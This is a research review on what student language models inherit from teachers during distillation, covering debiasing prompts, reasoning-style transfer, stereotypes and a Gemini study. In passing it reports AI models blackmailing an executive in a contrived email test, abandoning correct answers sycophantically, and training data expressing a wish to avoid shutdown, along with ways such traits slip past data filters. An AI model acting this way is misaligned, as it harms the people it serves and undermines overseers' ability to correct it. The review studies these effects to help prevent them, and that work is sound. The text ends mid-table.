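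Careless testing can also raise the ratio. If the guess is "all even", about seven in eight random triples will contradict it, which gives a ratio of 7. This may be why Qwen3-32B scored 0.50 when it answered immediately but only 0.14 when it wrote a reasoning trace first, even though it solved more games with the trace (41% compared with 33%).

### The Think-in-Opposites prompt

The researchers borrowed a technique that psychologists had used to train people. In their Think-in-Opposites prompt, they ask the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. Starting from 2, 4, 6, a player might replace the even numbers with odd ones and test 3, 5, 7 (yes), then make the gaps unequal with 3, 5, 20 (yes), then reverse the order with 7, 5, 3 (no). These results suggest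 that the order of the numbers matters, but that even numbers and equal gaps don't.

Across six models that wrote reasoning traces, this prompt raised the average success rate from 42% to 55% and the average ratio from 0.30 to 0.46. In models that answered immediately, success rose by only 6 percentage points and the ratio did not change significantly.

### Training the habit into a student

To make the prompt unnecessary, the researchers had teachers play 1,600 games with it and turned all 45 test turns from each game into training examples, for a total of 72,000. Each example consists of the dialogue so far and the teacher's next test, including its reasoning trace. The student sees the ordinary instructions in place of the Think-in-Opposites ones, so it learns to respond as if it had been given the Think-in-Opposites advice. The examples come from both solved and unsolved games and leave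 out the turns in which the teacher states a guess, so the training focuses on choosing tests rather than naming rules.

The students were Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, trained with adapters. The researchers tested them on 80 games with rules that were absent from training, though some were similar to training rules. For example, the test rules included "all odd" and "descending", while the students had trained on "all even" and "ascending".

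| Model | Prompt during the test | Success | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 8B, original | Think-in-Opposites | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 32B, original | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 32B, original | Think-in-Opposites | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 8B student of 8B with Think-in-Opposites | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 32B student of 32B with Think-in-Opposites | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.33 |
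| 8B student of 32B with ordinary prompt | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 8B student of 32B with Think-in-Opposites | Ordinary | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The last student's success rate almost tripled, from 0.21 to 0.59. The paper's significance tests list a gain of 0.44 for this student, which would make the final rate 0.65, so one of the figures must be wrong. Training did little harm to ordinary arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 8B model that learned from its own prompted outputs fell from 91.9% to 89.9%, and the other three students scored slightly higher than their original models.

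The 32B model with the ordinary prompt is the closest thing to a neutral teacher in this experiment. Its student's success rate rose by 23 percentage points to 0.44 without Think-in-Opposites, compared with a 38-point gain for the best student. The student improved this much even though its teacher was about as biased as the untrained 8B model. The student's ratio rose from 0.15 to 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement in success therefore seems to come from imitating a more capable model, with little change in confirmation bias.

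Think-in-Opposites accounts for the remaining 15 points of success and for a rise in the ratio from 0.22 to 0.38. The gap between the prompted teacher and the neutral teacher's student was 0.32 (0.54 − 0.22), and the prompted teacher's student closed half of it. This is reasonable evidence of transmission, but 15 points is only 12 games out of 80, and there was one student of each kind. The 32B model also wrote about 1,450 tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites and 1,030 without it, so the two students learned from reasoning of different lengths as well as different tests.

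The two students that learned from their own prompted outputs have no such comparison. Each would need a control copy trained on tests that the same model wrote under the ordinary prompt, because training on one's own outputs can change behaviour by itself. Gupta and colleagues included this kind of control when they trained models to resist misleading hints, keeping the same target answers but removing the hints from the prompts. The control reduced hint-following in a Gemma model by two thirds as much as the full method did, but increased it in a Llama model.

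Distillation doesn't always pass on a teacher's reduced bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods and found that ordinary distillation did not reliably preserve their benefits. Many students relied on misleading cues more than their teachers did, and transfer worked best between models of similar size. In the rule game, the 32B student learned from its own prompted outputs, so it was the same size as its teacher, but its ratio was only 0.33, compared with 0.54 for the teacher. It still solved as many games as its teacher, which also suggests that the ratio captures only part of what makes a model good at the game.

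### Blickets and mathematics

If the students learned to look for refutations in general, they should also do better at other tasks. The researchers checked this with the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. The model places objects on a machine, sees whether the machine turns on, and has to work out which objects matter and how they combine, for example whether one is enough or all are necessary.

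The 32B student's success rate improved from 57% to 77%, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. None of the 8B students improved significantly. The student of the ordinary 32B teacher scored 36% with a ratio of 0.53, and the student of the Think-in-Opposites teacher scored 38% with a ratio of 0.51. These two students had differed in the number game, but here they performed nearly the same. The 32B result is the best evidence that the training taught something general, but it is also the only one without a neutral teacher.

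Giving the original 32B model a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for Blickets worked better than training, with 86% success. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they adapted five human techniques against stereotyping into procedures for language models. The two highest-ranked methods both had the model revise its answers under guidance at inference time, and only one also involved training.

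Jhaveri and colleagues also gave models hard competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed five more attempts. After training on the number game, the 8B model's final accuracy rose from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on a second set, Beyond AIME. The 32B model's gains were small and not significant. Oddly, the 8B model improved at mathematics but not at Blickets, which resemble the training task much more closely. Practice with long dialogues might have helped it to use feedback, regardless of the kind of tests in them. The researchers could have checked this by giving the mathematics problems to a student trained on ordinary tests, but they did not.

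### A disposition or a recipe?

The student could have learned three things from the teacher. The first is the format of the game. Models that wrote reasoning traces broke the format on 36 to 47% of turns, usually by stating a rule when they should have proposed a triple. The training examples show the correct format 72,000 times. But format errors did not use up turns, because the researchers asked again, so better formatting probably explains little of the gain.

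The student could also have learned a recipe of choosing a feature, reversing it, and testing the result. The teacher's reasoning traces probably include these steps, since the teacher was prompted to work that way, and a student that reproduces such traces is in effect giving itself the instructions its own prompt lacks. At most, the student may have learned a disposition to look for evidence that would prove its current guess wrong.

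Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, separated the effect of a teacher's format from that of its strategy. Two of their teachers were programs that kept explicit probabilities for every possible answer. Both used the same format and updated their probabilities in the same way, but one asked the question it expected to be most informative and the other asked at random. When the task was to work out hidden logic circuits, students of the informative teacher solved 92% of cases and students of the random teacher solved 50%. A third teacher, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could ask only valid questions but chose them badly. Its students also asked valid questions but solved almost no circuits. Format alone helped very little here, and the students clearly learned their teacher's way of choosing questions.

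The improvement did not carry over to new tasks. When Li and colleagues trained students on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third, the students did no better than the untrained model, within the margin of error. A student can evidently learn to ask good questions in one setting without getting better at investigation in general. Each result comes from a single training run, but the finding fits the 8B students' failure to improve on Blickets.

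A similar control for the rule game would be a teacher with an equally long prompt that tells it to pick one feature of the example and propose a triple that shares it. Its student would train on the same format and step-by-step style, but without the attempts at refutation. To test whether a student has learned only the recipe or a disposition to seek refutations, the researchers could use games in which the hidden rule is narrower than the obvious guess. A student following the recipe would keep reversing features, while one trying to refute its guess would switch to tests that fit the guess, as with 3, 5, 9 above.

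Examining the student's internal representations could also help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on the outputs of an ideal statistical reasoner with one trained on the correct answers. The model trained on the reasoner's outputs came closer to ideal reasoning, and its middle layers encoded quantities from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Swapping the encoded beliefs between the two models transferred part of this advantage, so the first model had learned more than a style of answering.

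### Sycophancy through preference data

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth, can also pass from teachers to students. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate for OLMo-3-7B was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation. In much of the preference data, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

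Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and text were identical, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. But swapping the labels also reverses every other difference between the two teachers, including the quality of their answers. Across 15 further pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so this correlation could partly reflect capability.

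Almost nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method rated most suspicious did not reduce the increase in sycophancy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which is closer to the distillation in the rule game, produced less than half of that increase. The contrast between two teachers seems to transmit sycophancy more strongly than one teacher's text does.

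Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, did use a neutral teacher. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to be sycophantic, had it write lists of numbers, and trained students on those lists. They trained control students on lists from the original GPT-2. After 250 lists, the sycophantic teacher's student gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time. However, the paper does not give the control students' rate, so readers cannot calculate how much of the 94% came from the teacher. Vir and Bhatnagar also scored the answers automatically by how closely they resembled reference texts, which is a crude way to tell whether a model is agreeing with a false claim.

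## What students copy from a teacher's written reasoning

A reasoning trace contains the steps that lead to an answer, but also a lot of surrounding wording, such as "wait", "let me check that", restarts and repeated summaries. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, so a student can lower its loss by predicting "wait" as well as by predicting the step that solves the problem. It could copy the teacher's tone and length without learning when to check a step or stop.

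Most of the evidence on what students copy comes from the students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with six smaller models it had trained on R1's writing.

### Length and difficulty

R1 tends to write longer reasoning traces for problems that take people longer to solve. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether R1's students do the same. The title refers to two Chinese idioms, one about a man who failed to copy the walk of the people of Handan and forgot his own, and the other about indigo dye, which is bluer than the plant it comes from.

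The researchers compared R1 and its six students with DeepSeek-V3 and six instruct models from the students' families. The problems covered arithmetic, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning and everyday judgements about causes, and earlier work had timed people on all of them. A model's cognitive alignment is the correlation

$$r = \text{corr}\big(\log(\text{tokens written}),\ \log(\text{human response time})\big).$$

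A value near 1 means the model writes most on the problems that people spend the most time on. In a second test, Hu and colleagues standardised the lengths within each task and compared the resulting patterns between models and people. This way, only the relative difficulty of problems of the same kind counted.

| Models | Cognitive alignment | Similarity to people within tasks | Similarity to R1 within tasks | Accuracy |
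|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | – | 97.2% |
| Instruct models (average) | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 85.7% |
| R1's students (average) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 90.0% |

The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but their output length varied differently from problem to problem. Their pattern resembled R1's slightly less than the instruct models' pattern did, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The fall in cognitive alignment from 0.53 to 0.34 was statistically significant.

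Hu and colleagues also divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy to get the number of tokens it uses per correct answer. A model that writes 300 tokens per problem and is right 75% of the time uses 400 tokens per correct answer. The students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruct models, and the researchers conclude that students lengthen their answers by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

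That conclusion doesn't fit the fall in alignment. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much as its instruct counterpart on every problem, the logarithm of every length would rise by the same amount, and the correlation with human times would not change. For the correlation to fall, the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others. The 2.44 figure fairly summarizes the average increase in length, but the interesting change is how unevenly the extra text is spread.

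The paper misleadingly calls the instruct models "pre-distillation" baselines. DeepSeek trained all but the largest student from base models, so most of the students never went through instruction training. That training may have raised the instruct models' alignment, in which case the students didn't lose any. The instruct models used as baselines for the two smallest students were also specialized for mathematics. The researchers had every model pick its most probable token at each step, which can send small reasoning models into loops and lengthen some traces for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

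Hu and colleagues suggest that R1 learned by reinforcement, so it kept producing long traces only where they helped it reach a right answer, whereas the students were given the finished traces with no sign of which parts had helped. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the cause could also be size, since R1 is many times larger than its students. Training a small model by reinforcement learning on similar problems would show which is responsible.

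The students answered 96.4% of the syllogisms correctly, compared with 83.9% for the instruct models. So they learned more from R1 than the style of its reasoning, even if they didn't learn how much reasoning a problem needs.

### When a borrowed style gets in the way

Copying another model's way of writing can make a capable student worse. In one group of experiments from 2026, researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts. The students' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, but some students became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning, even when the teacher was the stronger model. A small amount of further training on non-mathematical answers that the student had written before the experiment restored most of its performance. Starting the student's response with a little of its own earlier text also helped.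 That such small interventions worked suggests that the student could still reason but was probably trying to do so in an unfamiliar style.

To separate style from content, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took a set of GPT-4.1 responses that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. They had GPT-4.1 and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, separately rewrite the same set to make the reasons more explicit, and trained one copy of the student on each version. The copy trained on the student's own rewrites kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did not. How closely the writer resembles the student therefore seems to matter more than the writer's ability.

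GPT-4.1's rewrites damaged the student's reasoning more than the student's own rewrites did, and they also produced stronger concern for animals and stronger self-preservation. The student may have weakened these traits when it rewrote the responses, so the content of the two sets may not have been equal. If a student paraphrases its teacher as a safeguard, the paraphrase may weaken a trait without removing it.

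In a larger experiment in the same paper, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning traces by Anthropic's Claude Opus, written to make the student less inclined to act in its own interest. This training lowered the student's GPQA accuracy. When they mixed in the student's own answers to unrelated prompts from the start, it kept the new behaviour and most of its accuracy. When they added those answers only afterwards, accuracy recovered but the behaviour weakened. Further training can therefore undo changes in behaviour as well as writing style, and it might also weaken biases or good habits that a student picked up from its teacher.

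Written reasons can also spread a behaviour to subjects outside the training examples. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects, where it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5%. The rate stayed just as high when the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss, so the student learned the behaviour from the stated policy. But an unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Still, a trace that states a biased rule may be more dangerous than one that only applies it.

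In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a teacher's ability without its style. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and their student was Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model. The two models took turns writing each reasoning trace. The student wrote connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher wrote the substantive parts, such as formulas and code. Each turn was at most 20 tokens long, and a small classifier ended it early if the text changed from one kind to the other.

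| Source of the 80,000 training examples | OJBench (competitive programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 18.8% | 60.2% |
| Teacher only | 8.7% | 55.8% |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 14.2% | 60.6% |
| Teacher and student taking turns | 25.4% | 59.3% |

The teacher's complete traces halved the student's score in the subject they were meant to teach. Traces that the teacher and student took turns writing raised it by more than a third. This is good evidence that the connecting phrases matter, but traces written entirely by the student (third row) also lowered the score, and an unfamiliar style can't easily explain that. The student wrote them after seeing a reference answer, which may have made them unlike its normal reasoning.

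Other studies also found that training on another model's text changes a student a lot. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that such training substantially shifted models' internal representations and outputs, while reinforcement learning on a model's own text preserved more of their general structure. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), an instruct model's accuracy fell from 69.5% to between 61% and 65% after it learned from reasoning traces, though the drop may be partly because its chat format had no place for them. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that performance in subjects outside the training data often fell at first, then recovered and improved with more training, so short experiments can exaggerate the harm. Huang and colleagues went through their data up to nine times, so too little training is unlikely to explain their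 result.

### Stereotypes, toxicity and privacy

A student that reasons in its teacher's style may also share the teacher's biases. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "Rich people are smelly", asked whether they agreed, and had another model judge whether each response was stereotyped. With a neutral system prompt, R1's students gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for instruct models. The researchers suggest that the teacher may have transferred or amplified biased associations.

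But they didn't test R1. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether the teacher agreed with stereotypes more often than its students, less often or not at all. There is no neutral teacher either. The results for individual students, in percent, also look quite different from the average:

| R1's student | Stereotyped responses: instruct model | Stereotyped responses: student | Toxicity: instruct model | Toxicity: student |
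|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 16 | 39 | 11.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, 7B | 2 | 2 | 32.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama, 8B | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0 | 0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |

Almost all of the increase in stereotyping comes from the smallest student. DeepSeek trained that student from a base model specialised in mathematics, but Kini and colleagues compared it with a general instruct model, so part of the gap may predate R1's influence. The increase was more consistent when the system prompt told the models to ignore content policies without naming a group to attack, with all four students worsening by 1 to 19 percentage points. When the prompt named a group, the 8B student gave fewer stereotyped responses than its instruct counterpart (22% compared with 79%).

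Average toxicity, which the researchers measured by having models continue offensive text, was nearly the same for the four instruct models in the table (20.0%) and the students (20.3%). Two students became more toxic and two less, and the range narrowed from 8–33% among the instruct models to 16–23% among the students. A shared teacher that pulled its students towards its own level would be expected to narrow the range in this way. The narrowing could also come from other features of the shared training data or, with only four students, from chance. Testing the teacher, R1, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

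The students leaked personal details less often than the instruct models. The researchers put several people's details in the prompt and then asked for one of them. After examples of the model refusing such requests, the leak rate was 5% for the students and 22% for the instruct models. After examples of the model complying, the rates were 50% and 97%, respectively. A general weakening of the students' earlier training would not explain this improvement.

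The paper also compares average stereotyping under neutral prompts across training routes: 4.5% for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 10.5% for distillation and 14.4% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning average depends on one of the group's three models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which gave stereotyped responses 43% of the time. The other two gave almost none. DeepScaleR's developers started from R1's 1.5B student, which already gave stereotyped responses 39% of the time, so most of DeepScaleR's 27-point rise over the instruct model was there before reinforcement learning began. Toxicity scores were also nearly identical for DeepScaleR (23.6%) and the student (23.3%).

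R1 was also the teacher for the "supervised fine-tuning" models, which their developers made by training instruct models on about a thousand R1 traces. The 1.5B version gave stereotyped responses 15.6% of the time, almost the same as its instruct model's 16%. Two students of equal size with the same teacher can thus have very different rates of stereotyping, depending on the starting model and the amount of data. The comparison is less reliable because training seems to have damaged this second student, which failed to give a verdict on any of the short ethics questions under a neutral prompt.

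### A bias direction that lost its effect

Researchers sometimes control a bias with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. *CogBias* (2026) found that cognitive biases leave recognisable patterns in a model's activations and that steering can partly reduce these biases, with side effects that depend on the type of bias. It did not test reasoning models.

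In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (ICML 2026 workshop), Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1's 8B student, which comes from the same base model. Each of their 470 questions, which cover 11 kinds of bias, has a tempting wrong answer called the lure. In a conjunction-fallacy question, for example, the lure is that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. The instruct model chose the lure 33.2% of the time and the distilled model 25.5%, though the distilled model still did badly on questions that test the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect.

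To find the bias direction, the researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from just before the model starts to write. They then added the direction at a fixed strength throughout each response. In the instruct model, on the three kinds of question where it was most vulnerable, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at one end of the range of strengths to 69% at the other, and the text stayed coherent. In the distilled model, the rate changed by no more than 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, at any of the four layers they tried.

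A linear classifier could pick out the distinction in the distilled model's activations, so the model still represented the bias, but pushing the activations along the classifier's direction didn't change its answers. The reasoning trace may be responsible. An instruct model answers soon after reading the question, whereas the distilled model first writes a long trace and bases its answer on that. Liu and Sreedhar also found that the linear pattern shifted as the trace went on, so a direction fitted before the first word may no longer match later in the trace.

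Another possible explanation is that the steering was too weak. The researchers used the same fixed scale in both models without calibrating it to the size of the distilled model's activations, and in one follow-up test the intervention hardly changed the model's predictions. They say that stronger, better-timed or multi-layer steering might work. Either way, a developer with a working bias control for an instruct model can't assume that it will work on a reasoning student from the same family.

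The lower lure rate doesn't mean that reasoning training removes biases in general. In Kraishan's comparison, reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Liu and Sreedhar also caution that a model that avoids the lure can still give a different wrong answer.

### Finding the reasoning style in an adapter

Students that copy long traces become both wordier and more hesitant, so we can't tell from their outputs which of the two they learned. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in the students' weights in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*

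The researchers interpolated between a reasoning model and an instruct model from the same family to make a teacher whose style they could change gradually. The instruct model's share, $\lambda$, runs from 0 (pure reasoning model) to 1 (pure instruct model), and they used six values for each of three pairs of models. The teacher's behaviour changed abruptly even though the weights changed in equal steps. In a pair based on R1's 1.5B student, the teacher marked off a section of reasoning in 91% of its responses at $\lambda = 0.2$ and in none at $\lambda = 0.4$.

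Kim and colleagues then trained three students, each with at most a billion parameters, on each teacher's solutions, which gives nine combinations of teacher pair and student. They used only mathematics problems that every teacher in the series had solved correctly, so the training sets had the same problems and correct answers but differed in how the solutions were written.

The adapters served as a measuring instrument. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over all the weights, but a rank-16 adapter changes each matrix's output in only 16 directions, and these are easy to compare. If the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ are the 16 directions of two adapters, their overlap is

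$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert^2}{16}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two adapters use the same 16-dimensional space. For unrelated adapters on a matrix with 2,048 outputs, it would be about 16/2,048, or 0.8%. The researchers compared adapters trained on teachers from before the change in behaviour and kept the five to eight directions that lay, on average, more than half inside each adapter's space. This shared subspace held 47 to 72% of the update (measured by squared size) in students of the pure reasoning teacher, but little of it remained in students of teachers that had stopped writing out their reasoning.

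To test what the subspace does, the researchers removed it from the adapters of the reasoning teacher's students. The table gives average results on a mathematics test across the nine combinations. Hesitation markers are expressions like "wait" and "let me check".

| Student | Hesitation markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
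| Trained on the reasoning model | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same, without the shared subspace | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Same, with responses cut short | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Trained on the instruct model | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Removing the subspace stopped the monologue and recovered most of the lost accuracy. One student of the reasoning model, asked how many divisors 196 has, divided 196 by number after number until it hit the limit of 7,680 tokens. With the subspace removed, it gave the right answer in 458 tokens. Cutting the responses to a similar length helped much less, so running out of tokens doesn't fully explain the students' lower accuracy.

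Removing other directions usually left far more hesitation than removing the shared subspace, but two of the comparisons weaken the finding. Hesitation markers fell nearly as far in most of the combinations when the researchers removed the update's largest components, and often when they removed random directions from within the update. In two of the three teacher pairs, removing the shared subspace also returned the students almost to their untrained accuracy. In those pairs, the subspace may contain most of what the students learned from the teacher, and the reasoning style may disappear only because nearly everything else does.

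The reverse test was to graft the subspace into students of the instruct model, which answer briefly. At its original strength, the graft had little effect in two of the three pairs. At double strength, it brought hesitation markers back in all nine combinations, but the students finished fewer than 5% of their responses on average. Most of the rest ran into loops. On the divisor question, one student kept repeating that 196 is "2 squared times 49 squared, which is 4 times 2001". Grafting the whole update at similar strength gave much the same result, with somewhat better accuracy. Reasoning text can also return by accident when people combine ordinary adapters.

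Kim and colleagues also amplified the subspace in students that already had it, while keeping the total size of the update fixed. If the subspace controlled the amount of hesitation, amplifying it should have produced more. Hesitation markers early in the response changed by a factor of between 0.87 and 1.79, and over whole responses they often fell. The subspace seems to switch hesitation on rather than control how much occurs, but this is hard to establish because, with the total size fixed, the researchers could amplify it by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6.

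The best evidence that the subspace stores more than length comes from the pair based on R1's 1.5B student. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the teacher's solutions shrank from about 1,350 words to 680 and its hesitation markers fell by two thirds, but the teacher still wrote in monologue and checked its work about as often. The students' adapters kept roughly half of the subspace. In the next step, the solutions shrank by a similar proportion, the monologue disappeared, and the adapters kept only 12 to 19%. If the subspace stored only length, the two losses should have been about equal. However, this is one pair of models, and the researchers chose the reference for measuring the losses after seeing the results of their other tests.

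Their students also reasoned poorly. In 41 of the 54 teacher-student combinations, training made the student less accurate. The instruct model could solve every training problem briefly, so the long solutions were unnecessary. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that reasoning fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the base model already has, and a student with half a billion parameters may have few to repurpose. The syllogism results suggest that larger students do gain from R1's traces. The removal test is worth repeating on a larger student to see whether it can lose the hesitation and keep the gain.

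## Gemini's date confusion and blackmail, passed on despite filtering

A developer who knows that a teacher has a fault can delete the completions that show it before training the student, but the student may still learn the fault, as happened when Blank and colleagues tried to filter out sycophancy. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update published in June 2026 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigates why, using Google's Gemini models. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning.

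The team had already found that this stage of training matters a great deal for Gemini. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, they gave the pretrained versions of two Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning. On a range of safety tests, these models scored very close to the finished products, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

### The traits and how the team scored them

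The study follows three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and the comparison models lack. One is date confusion, or doubting that the year is 2026. The team gave the model 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often it expressed this doubt in its reasoning trace or answer.

Another trait is blackmail, measured with a modified version of a well-known and highly contrived test. The model handles a company's email, finds evidence of an executive's affair, and could use it as leverage. The score is the percentage of runs in which it does. The last trait is negative emotion. The team repeatedly told the model it was wrong and rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

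Other language models did all of this scoring, so the results depend on how they scored borderline cases. Date confusion has also been hard to find elsewhere. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. Another test found no such doubt in 704 responses from 11 Gemma and Gemini models, but it may have been too weak, since some of those were recent Gemini models.

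### Same prompts, different teachers

To find where the traits come from, the team compared the training pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash, which ends up with the traits, and OLMo 3, which doesn't. The pipelines differ in their base models, prompts and completions. The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and paired them with four sets of completions. The original OLMo completions came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second set, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each. The team then trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

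If pretraining had fixed a trait, all four students would show it. If the trait depended on Gemini's usual prompts, none would, because all four trained on OLMo's prompts. If it came from the completions, whether a student showed it would depend on which model wrote them.

Date confusion and blackmail in students depended on the teacher. Both persisted in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on the original OLMo data, and the students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low when their teachers did. The scores matched only roughly, with students showing less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. A teacher's blackmail rate is therefore not an upper limit on its student's.

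Training on OLMo 3 data seems to have changed what the Gemini student did with an opportunity to blackmail, and not only its ability to notice one. This student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, but was the least likely to take it. OLMo 3 itself never blackmailed anyone, probably because it hardly ever noticed that it could.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and it made little difference which model wrote the completions. The cause may therefore be something specific to Gemini's prompts or to the completions written for them. Pretraining probably contributes too, because an OLMo base model trained on the same OLMo data showed significantly less distress than the Gemini base model.

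These comparisons show that the choice of teacher matters, but the teachers differ in much more than the traits, including ability and style. A strictly neutral teacher would be a Gemini 3.1 Pro without date confusion, and none of the comparisons includes one.

The researchers also mixed Gemini and OLMo completions at random in various proportions. Date confusion rose almost linearly with Gemini's share. The blackmail rate was noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini examples.

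### Replacing completions works, but dropping them doesn't

The central experiment changed the teacher for chosen prompts only. An automated rater picked out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the OLMo completion mentioned a date. The team then trained four students:

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's completions | OLMo's completions | Present |
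| OLMo's completions | Gemini's completions | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's completions | Almost unchanged from all-Gemini data |
| Dropped | OLMo's completions | Almost unchanged from all-OLMo data |

The team found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts that led to role-play. Changing which model answered 5 to 7% of the prompts could add or remove a trait, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

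"Necessary" is too strong a word for these subsets, which Google DeepMind describes as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. The student in the third row of the table never sees Gemini's date completions but still becomes confused about dates, so the other 9,266 completions must be enough to cause the trait. The student in the second row trains on the same 9,266 completions plus 734 in which another model deals with dates, and it doesn't develop the trait. Those 734 completions probably teach it how to handle dates. A student with no such examples has to generalise from the rest of Gemini's writing, and ends up behaving like Gemini.

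To use this method, a developer needs a second teacher without the fault and has to know which prompts to give it. The link between blackmail and role-play prompts is less obvious than the link between date confusion and prompts about dates. Google DeepMind interprets Gemini's blackmail as a result of its readiness to play along with fictional scenarios. If so, the student would inherit a willingness to role-play, which the test would record as blackmail.

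The role-play result is also less specific than the date result. Replacing the other subsets changed date confusion only about as much as the number of replaced completions would predict, but almost every replacement changed the blackmail rate. One subset contained 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety training dataset, that one of the two models had refused to answer. Using Gemini's completions for those prompts and OLMo's for all the rest increased blackmail. Small random samples of Gemini's text also seem to have a large effect, so part of the role-play subset's effect might come from Gemini's text in general rather than from role-play.

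### The same test on open models

In a follow-up with openly available models, an independent researcher found a similar difference between dropping and replacing. The researcher trained an adapter for each student on its teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo distribution. For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model with 120 billion parameters. The follow-up also tested censorship, measured as the share of documented facts on politically sensitive Chinese topics that a model actively denied. For that test, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was the small base model Llama-3.2-3B.

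| Model | Blackmail | Facts denied |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
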